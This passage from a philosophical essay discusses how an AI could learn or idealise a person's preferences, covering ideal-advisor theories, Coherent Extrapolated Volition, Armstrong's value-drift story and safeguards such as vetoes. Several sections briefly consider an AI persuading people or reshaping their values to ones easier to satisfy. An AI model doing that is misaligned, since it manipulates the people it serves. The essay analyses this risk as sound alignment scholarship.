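This resembles Armstrong's method up to the last step, where he adds everything up. He thinks it safer to fix a utility function at the start, because otherwise a person's final preferences will depend on accidents such as the order in which she meets her options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that someone with gaps in her preferences needn't lose money. She can refuse any offer worse than something she has already turned down. If the traveller has swapped Cardiff for Bangkok, she won't pay £20 to swap back, because she has already given up Cardiff without the charge. This doesn't fully answer Armstrong, because the city she ends up in still depends on what the agent happened to offer first. Whether that matters depends on whether a person who can't rank two cities has any reason to mind which she gets.

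Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept utility functions for narrow tasks, such as travel planning, where people usually know how to trade one value against another. A machine could learn such a function for someone's holidays and do little harm, provided that nobody used it for decisions outside that task, such as whether the person should emigrate.

They think a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, rather than the traveller's preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the matter should negotiate those standards. If she angrily tells such an assistant to cancel her Cardiff booking, it might hold the booking until the evening and ask again. The assistant doesn't have to determine which of her moods is right, but whoever wrote its standards had to decide that anger was a reason to wait.

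*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that standards for a role can be as hard to compare as the values they replace. A good assistant should respect a user's decisions and also protect her from avoidable losses. If she wants to cancel a non-refundable ticket, these standards conflict, and the role doesn't determine how much weight each should get. The best reply is that an assistant can be good without resolving every conflict, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want machines to make hard choices explicit. If she is there to decide, the assistant could tell her what she would lose and leave the decision to her.

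*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, a position paper from June 2026, agrees that matching preferences is the wrong aim, but argues that negotiation may approve harmful values if the people negotiating hold them. It would put a fixed minimum standard first, and acknowledges that this would rule out a great many preferences people actually have. This approach might well protect other people better, but it moves even further from finding out what one person wants.

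*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the complaint that training methods treat preferences as static, and extends it to the values behind them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences in layers and partly through talking to the machine, so it is unclear which layer should have authority. It also argues that if satisfying expressed preferences is the only test, a machine can pass by changing what people want. Armstrong saw this danger too, and wanted to remove any incentive for the machine to influence the answers it learns from.

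### The same conflicts under each method

| Approach | Noise | Confabulated reasons | Hypocrisy | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's synthesis | Averages it out | Counts a false reason if she believes it and it shapes her judgements | Ignores a wish she knows to be false, counts one she has talked herself into | Weighs the moods together, unless a meta-preference favours one |
| Bernheim and Rangel | Loses a ranking after one slip | Ignores reasons | Ignores what she professes; leaves a gap if she acts differently in public | Leaves a gap, unless the designer drops one mood |
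| Goldin and Reck | Mistakes some lucky guesses for consistency | Ignore reasons | Rely on people who act the same in public and in private | Rely on people whose choices don't change with mood |
| Infante and colleagues | Accept that she may slip, but assume no full ranking behind her choices | Don't use reasons to look for a hidden preference | Don't treat either her standard or her conduct as the true self | Let her choose at the time |
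| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Explain errors by limited time and attention | Use reasons as justifications, even if they were not causes | Judge by the standards of the assistant's role | Use those standards when her preferences conflict over time |

The approaches differ most in how they handle confabulation. The two economic methods avoid it by ignoring reasons, so they also lose the evidence that reasons can provide about cases the person has never faced. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reasons may not cause choices, but point out that people can still use them to justify what they do. A designer can treat what the shoppers said about the quality of the stockings as this kind of justification, but not the arguments people give for an opinion that an experimenter has just attributed to them.

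Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also treat human errors as shortcuts that save time and effort, and give more weight to decisions made after longer thought. This makes some absurd explanations less likely, such as that the donor always picks what she values least. But it would also give more weight to the excuses people seem to make for their selfish choices when they have time to think.

A designer could combine some of these methods, starting with Bernheim and Rangel's rule, ignoring very rare choices, and letting the machine act freely on whatever the rule ranks. That would be enough to keep the traveller out of Amsterdam. For the pairs the rule leaves open, the designer could try Armstrong's weights and check whether reasonable changes to them alter the answer. The ranking for the woman with £20 fails this test, because it flips when the multiplier falls from 2 to 1.5. In such cases the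 machine could ask her, and if it can't, choose whichever option is easier to undo. She can keep the £20 today and still give it away tomorrow, so a machine that follows this rule will tend to favour keeping the money each time she is undecided.

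## Asking what a better-informed self would want

The woman who can't decide whether to keep £20 or give it to strangers might decide easily if she knew what the strangers would do with it. The designer could try to work out what she would want if she knew more and had thought it through, instead of weighing her present preferences. Philosophers have developed this idea into ideal-advisor theories, which define what is good for a person, or what she has reason to do, by what an improved version of her would want.

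On most of these theories, giving the money away is worth doing because the improved self would want it, rather than because the improved self has detected a value that was there already.

### Four ways to improve a person

Peter Railton's 1986 version features a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything relevant about Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are in Lonnie's interest.

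Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, not what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself. Someone who knows everything about a city has no use for a guidebook, for example, but he would want his ignorant self to carry one. Michael Smith, who defended a related theory in *The Moral Problem* (1994), made the same point with an example from Gary Watson. A squash player is furious after losing badly. If he were fully rational, he would calmly shake the winner's hand. But as he is, he may hit the winner with his racket if he goes near him, so his fully rational self would tell him to leave.

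Smith considers a person fully rational if they have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate well, which includes adjusting their desires until they fit together. He expects all fully rational people to agree in the end about what to do in any given circumstances.

In 1989, David Lewis put more weight on how vividly a person grasps facts than on how many she knows. Someone can know the death toll of a famine with no idea what it is like to starve. He held that something is a value if we would value it given the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. He took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, so an addict who craves a drug but hates the craving doesn't value the drug.

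Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, adapted the idea for machines. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should start from what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky would extrapolate much further, imagining how Fred would develop over years in the company of other people, and would leave out any desire that Fred wouldn't want included. The AI would do this for everybody and look for strong agreement among the results.

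| Theory | What improves | What stays fixed | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railton | Knowledge and reasoning | The person's underlying make-up, and the circumstances she needs advice about | What the improved self wants the actual self to want |
| Lewis | Imaginative acquaintance | Her other dispositions | What she would then want to want |
| Smith | Beliefs, deliberation and the coherence of her desires | The circumstances she needs advice about | What the improved self wants her to do |
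| Yudkowsky | Knowledge, speed of thought, character and social experience | Her present mind as the starting point, including her wishes about how to extrapolate it | What improved people agree on |

More can go wrong as the extrapolation goes further. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where nobody can predict what a person would come to want, and "muddle" for cases where her wishes contradict each other, as when she would reject a banana if she had one and complain if she didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her. Fred's distance is short because he would accept box B as soon as somebody showed him the diamond. If the distance were long, he would find his own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible. If there is too much spread or muddle, the AI should ask its programmers or shut down instead of guessing.

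### Comparing lives from the inside

To advise the traveller on whether to emigrate or have a child, an improved self would need to know what each of the possible lives is like. In 1994 David Sobel argued that nobody can know this about all of them from a single point of view. A written report of a life isn't enough, because she would read it with tastes formed by her own life. If she lived the lives one after another, her memories of the earlier ones would change the later ones. Sobel's example is an Amish woman who doesn't know what else the world offers. Nobody who remembers the alternatives can experience that life as she does. If the improved self instead forgot each life as it ended and then recovered all the memories together, it is doubtful that she could compare the lives sensibly.

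Connie Rosati added in 1995 that living different lives would make the traveller into different people. She might need to be patient and trusting to appreciate a life of prayer from the inside, but neither patient nor trusting to appreciate a life of currency speculation. An advisor who could appreciate both would have a personality quite unlike hers, and she could reasonably ask why that advisor's preferences should bind her.

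Sobel also suggested that a vastly superior advisor might see her ordinary self's life much as we see life with severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

The best reply is to stop relying on a single self who knows every possible life. Few decisions require comparing them all, and a designer could use several improved selves who each know two or three lives well. One who has both emigrated and stayed at home could advise on emigrating. But if one advisor prefers emigrating to staying, another prefers staying to joining a monastery, and another prefers the monastery to emigrating, their combined preferences are circular, like the traveller's. Using several selves keeps much of the useful advice, but it doesn't guarantee a ranking of lives that a utility function could represent.

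### Why idealise?

David Enoch asked "Why Idealize?" in the title of a 2005 paper. We trust someone with a good view of an accurate clock to tell us the time because she is more likely to be right about a fact that doesn't depend on her. But if the improved self's wishes are what make things valuable, there is no independent fact for her to be right about. It is then unclear why her wishes should count for more than those of the actual woman, or of the same woman after three glasses of wine. A philosopher could idealise just to avoid the embarrassing result that milk is good for Lonnie, but Enoch thought this would be ad hoc.

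Railton can answer that a better-informed self's wants do track something, since facts about Lonnie's body explain why clear fluids would help him. Sobel, despite his own objections to full information, offered a more general answer in 2009. People want things under some description, and if the description is false, they don't get what they wanted. Fred chooses box A because he wants a diamond, but the box doesn't contain one. More information would make his wish fit the thing he is choosing, and this doesn't require an independent truth about value.

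This seems a good defence of correcting factual errors, and perhaps of Lewis's vivid imagination too, but it doesn't extend to calm, empathy or consistency. The traveller who prefers Bangkok when she is angry, for example, may know as much about it then as when she is calm.

Yudkowsky would justify further improvements by appealing to the person's own wishes. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, and the stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan. By Fred's own standard, an AI that helped him commit the murder would not be helping him. Because this argument relies on Fred's wish to hate nobody, it is only as strong as the evidence that the wish is sincere and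 would last.

### No slot to read the values from

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was sympathetic to this family of theories but raised several doubts about it in 2021. He compares a person with a robot whose programmers have written the goal "maximise paperclips" in a particular place in its code. They can make the robot cleverer and better informed, then check the same place to confirm that the goal hasn't changed. People's beliefs, habits and wishes are tangled together, with no separate place where their goals are written, and idealising is meant to turn them into something as definite as the robot's goal.

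A designer therefore can't test a procedure by checking that it leaves the traveller's values unchanged, because her values are supposed to be whatever the procedure produces. Brainwashing would also produce a definite set of values, and a blow to the head might too, so the designer needs some other reason to rule out both.

Carlsmith points out that a being with full information would hardly be human, so this requirement may be less neutral than it looks. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny mirrors but cannot explain why to the ordinary Carlsmith, who would rather have a field of happy puppies. This version of him may have seen something precious, or it may have become an alien that happens to have started out as him.

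The designer could instead let the traveller choose the procedure. But she may be as undecided about how to reflect as she is about Cardiff and Bangkok, and she may choose badly. He could ask which procedure she would choose if she were already idealised, but he would first have to know how to idealise her. Her approval of the procedure afterwards isn't enough either. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips will be grateful for the brainwashing because it led to more paperclips.

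A defender can reply that the idealisation doesn't have to be exact. Carlsmith accepts that hardly any plausible version of a person would want to spend her life eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for her to do so, however we settle the details. Where her improved selves disagree, he thinks she has to make a choice that none of them can make for her. He treats them as advisors, whose advice she may reject even when they all agree. This position is attractive for a person deciding how to live, but it gives less guidance to a machine that has to act when she isn't available to choose.

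### Where reflection starts and where it ends

Experiments on order effects and justification suggest that people's conclusions sometimes depend on where they begin, so a designer's choice of idealisation procedure may affect the result. Philosophers endorsed different principles depending on which case they had read first, and people who defended an opinion falsely attributed to them moved towards it. An idealisation procedure would require a person to give many reasons, and each could slightly change the preferences she takes into the next question.

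A simple model shows how this could matter. Let x be how much more she likes Cardiff than Bangkok. In each round of reflection, half of her existing lean fades, and she defends whichever city she now prefers, which adds 0.5 in its favour:

new x = 0.5x + 0.5 if x is positive, and 0.5x − 0.5 if x is negative

If she starts at +0.1, she moves to 0.55, then 0.775, then 0.89, and approaches +1. If she starts at −0.1, she approaches −1. The initial difference of 0.2, which might have come from the order of two brochures, grows toward 2.

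Suppose she also learns facts that add 0.2 in Cardiff's favour in every round. Starting from +0.1, she approaches +1.4. Starting from −0.1, she still ends up preferring Bangkok, by 0.6, although every fact she learned favoured Cardiff. The starting point stops mattering only if the facts add more in each round than the 0.5 she adds by justifying herself.

The numbers are invented, and no experiment has followed people through enough rounds to show whether the effects build up like this. Since a single justification usually has a modest effect, strong evidence should often outweigh it. The traveller will presumably decide against a city with a cholera outbreak even if she favoured it at first. The danger is greater in close cases and in questions of pure value, where there may be few facts to correct her. Once she has settled on an answer, more reflection won't reveal the problem, because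 her views will be consistent and she will have plenty of reasons for them.

The order in which a person receives information can matter even if she eventually receives all of it. A commenter on *Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013) suggested that a hundred heartwarming stories might make a person care more about others, while a hundred stories of people treating each other badly might make her care less. Someone who hears the kind stories first may see the cruel ones as exceptions, while the kind stories may seem naive to someone who hears the cruel ones first.

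The best reply is that a well-informed traveller would also know about order effects and correct for them. She might well want to, since few people like to think their values depend on which brochure they read first. But to do so, she would need to know the effect's size and direction in her own case, or what she would have thought if she had read no brochure. Even expert philosophers didn't manage to correct for order effects. She might do better to accept that she could reach either conclusion, which in Yudkowsky's terms would mean reporting the spread instead of removing it.

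### When a person learns where her motive came from

Being better informed includes knowing more about oneself. Carlsmith gives the example of Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject that passion if she knew it came from wanting to impress a friend and fit in with her peers. One might conclude that she never really cared about the cause.

An accidental or unflattering origin is not enough to discredit a value. If it were, most values would be discredited. Many people take up an instrument to impress someone and still play it 30 years later, long after losing touch with that person. People love their home towns because they happened to grow up there, and would have loved other towns for the same reason.

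The origin can still matter as evidence. If Betty believes the cause saves lives only because Beatrice says so, learning this gives her a reason to check. The origin may also help predict what she will do, because a passion that depends on Beatrice's approval will probably fade if Beatrice moves abroad. The designer could test this by asking whether Betty would still give to the cause if Beatrice never found out. If she would, she now cares about the cause for its own sake, whatever first drew her to it.

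Before any of that, he should make sure that the story is true. "You only care because you want to impress your friend" is a claim about why someone cares, and people are bad at judging such claims about themselves. Betty may accept it because it sounds shrewd, just as shoppers accepted that they had chosen their stockings for the quality. An AI that gave her a false account of her motives could talk her out of a value without telling her anything false about the cause she cares about.

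Even a true account could lead to two different results, depending on when Betty hears it. Suppose the designer first asks her whether people should support causes to impress their friends. She says no, then learns that this is her own motive and gives up the cause. If she learns about her motive first, she may decide that motives don't matter as long as the money arrives. Order mattered in the same way for Batson's participants in front of the mirror.

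Fred's case is easier because he rejected hatred as a reason for killing before anyone looked into his motives, and Yudkowsky supposes that this conviction would grow stronger as Fred matured. If Betty has no settled view about which motives are respectable, she has to decide what to make of the discovery.

### Seven Armstrongs

In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Stuart Armstrong imagines using an idealisation procedure on himself. The story shows how a series of improvements could go wrong even if the person wants every one of them.

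1. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards people and begins to care more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 sees no good reason to favour humans and extends his altruism equally to all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 finds sentience too vague a boundary and increases his altruism towards all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 notices that viruses blur the boundary of life, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
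6. Armstrong 6 reflects that anything might be beautiful to somebody, and makes himself value everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is troubled that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in stasis.

Each Armstrong chooses the next, but Armstrong 1 would be appalled by Armstrong 7. Even if each self in a chain approves of the next, the first may not approve of the last. Suppose Armstrong 1 has a 95% chance of approving of any single change, independently of the others. The chance that he would approve of all six changes is then about 74%. If there were 50 changes, it would be under 8%.

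Some of these steps rest on bad arguments. A vague boundary doesn't make everything on either side of it equal, just as the lack of a sharp line between short and tall doesn't make everyone the same height. Yudkowsky would make the person know more and think faster at each stage, so the later Armstrongs should be good at spotting such mistakes. This is probably the best reply to the story as written, but Armstrong meant the details only as an illustration. Better reasoning would not stop a drift that involved no mistake, such as caring slightly more about animals and slightly less about people each year.

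Yudkowsky concedes the difficulty in a joking comment on the post. He imagines showing the story to a young AI as an example of what not to do, and the AI asks him which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it.

The process hasn't always failed when the person it started with rejects the result. Another of Armstrong's readers was reminded of an eighteenth-century man who refuses to grant black people rights because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. He would have been right about where the argument led, but wrong to reject it. The designer needs a way to distinguish that man's horror from Armstrong 1's. Both reject the conclusion because it conflicts with what they value now, so the strength of their reactions can't distinguish the two cases.

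### Insight or persuasion

One natural test is whether the person changed her mind because she learned something or because somebody manipulated her. To tell these apart, Carlsmith considers the rule that if a speaker could have convinced her of anything, including the opposite, then being convinced by him is no reason to trust the conclusion. The rule identifies some manipulation, but it would also count against her love of her home town, since she would have come to love almost any town she grew up in.

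The rule also lets through influences that work only with one message. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of factual and logical errors, that turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it regards it as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she thinks it opened her eyes. If values are whatever reflection produces, no further fact would show which of her opinions is right, so the designer has to take a side when deciding whether the procedure should include the novel.

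The question is practical because an AI would probably guide such reflection, and it might be very good at persuading people. Suppose it talks the traveller into giving a large sum to charity. She may be glad she gave and understand the cause better afterwards, but we couldn't tell from the donation alone whether insight or pressure led her to give.

The more persuasive a guide is, the less the traveller's agreement shows about what she would have concluded by herself. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 50% chance that the traveller would have reached a given conclusion alone. A clumsy guide wins her agreement 60% of the time if she would have reached it and 20% of the time if she wouldn't, so her agreement raises the probability to 75%. For a brilliant guide the figures might be 90% and 80%, and her agreement then raises the probability only to 53%. A guide can have this effect without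 any bad intention, just by being good at explaining things in a way that appeals to her.

A designer could respond by giving her two guides who argue for opposite conclusions, so that their skill partly cancels out. He could also let her look things up alone before either guide speaks, and choose guides with nothing to gain from the result. He should be especially wary of an AI that will later have to satisfy the values it helped her form, because some values would be much easier to satisfy than others.

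### Safeguards

Several of the proposed safeguards involve running the procedure more than once. The real traveller can start afresh only once, but a designer with a good simulation of her could run many copies, giving each a slightly different mood, set of questions and reading list. If most of them end up preferring Cardiff, the order of the brochures probably isn't the reason. The simulation would have to be much better than Park and colleagues' simulations, which nobody tested on months of reflection.

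Agreement among the copies could also come from the procedure. In the comments on his post, Armstrong suggests counting the different endpoints. If ten trillion moral starting points led to only a thousand endpoints, he would conclude that the process was flawed. A reader objected that good methods often lead from many starting points to a few good answers, and Smith, who expects rational people to converge, would presumably agree. The designer could compare the traveller's copies with copies of people whose values are very different from hers. If everyone ends up preferring Cardiff, then either Cardiff has something to offer anyone or the procedure pushes people towards it. Either way, the designer has learned little about what sets her apart.

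He could then act only on the values that survive nearly every run. One reader of Armstrong's post thought his wish to end involuntary human death would almost certainly survive, but that his concern for animals would be less certain to survive the simpler their brains were. This approach would lead to fewer disasters but would not produce a complete ranking. The designer has to choose a cut-off, because if a value had to survive every run, a single freak run could eliminate it.

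Yudkowsky suggests a stricter standard for acting than for refraining. If there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, that is no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. He later moved these rules out of the AI's starting instructions because he feared they would make it too hard to correct the programmers' first attempt. For a single person, the asymmetry still seems sensible where doing nothing is fairly safe, but it works badly where doing nothing is harmful. For example, a patient who needs dialysis can't wait until nearly all her improved selves agree that life on dialysis is worth living.

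Taking small steps protects a person's values less than it seems to, because all of Armstrong's steps were small. Another reader proposed a limit of two or three changes, which the person could later raise or lower. This would have stopped Armstrong while he still cared more about people than rocks, but a designer can make any change count as one step by describing it broadly enough. Being able to go back also doesn't help if nobody wants to. Armstrong 6 could restore his old values at any time, but he won't, because his present values imply that would be a mistake. Someone who hasn't changed therefore has to decide whether to go back. This could be the original person, who might read about the results without going through the reflection herself.

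That amounts to giving the present self a veto. Yudkowsky considers something similar for humanity, a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. He worries that this would let people in the past overrule people in the future. Americans in 1800 would have rejected much of the America of 2000, and he notes that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A veto would have protected Armstrong 1 from Armstrong 7, but it would also have kept the eighteenth-century man from ever changing his mind.

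A veto does less harm when the machine serves only one person. If the traveller wrongly refuses to let it act on her improved self's love of opera, she misses some opera and can change her mind next year. Yudkowsky himself says that when one human being helps another, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should normally settle the matter. A veto can do more harm when her choices affect others. If her improved self would stop eating chicken from cruel farms and she vetoes the change, the chickens suffer most of the harm. An outright veto therefore suits choices about her holidays better than choices about how she treats others, though limiting her veto over the latter means relying on a moral standard that didn't come from her.

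She also has to understand what she is vetoing. She can judge a plan to sell her house and move to a monastery much better than a list of weights on abstract values, so the designer should show her what the machine would do. Someone other than the guide should describe the plan to her, because a guide who can talk her into new values can probably talk her out of a veto.
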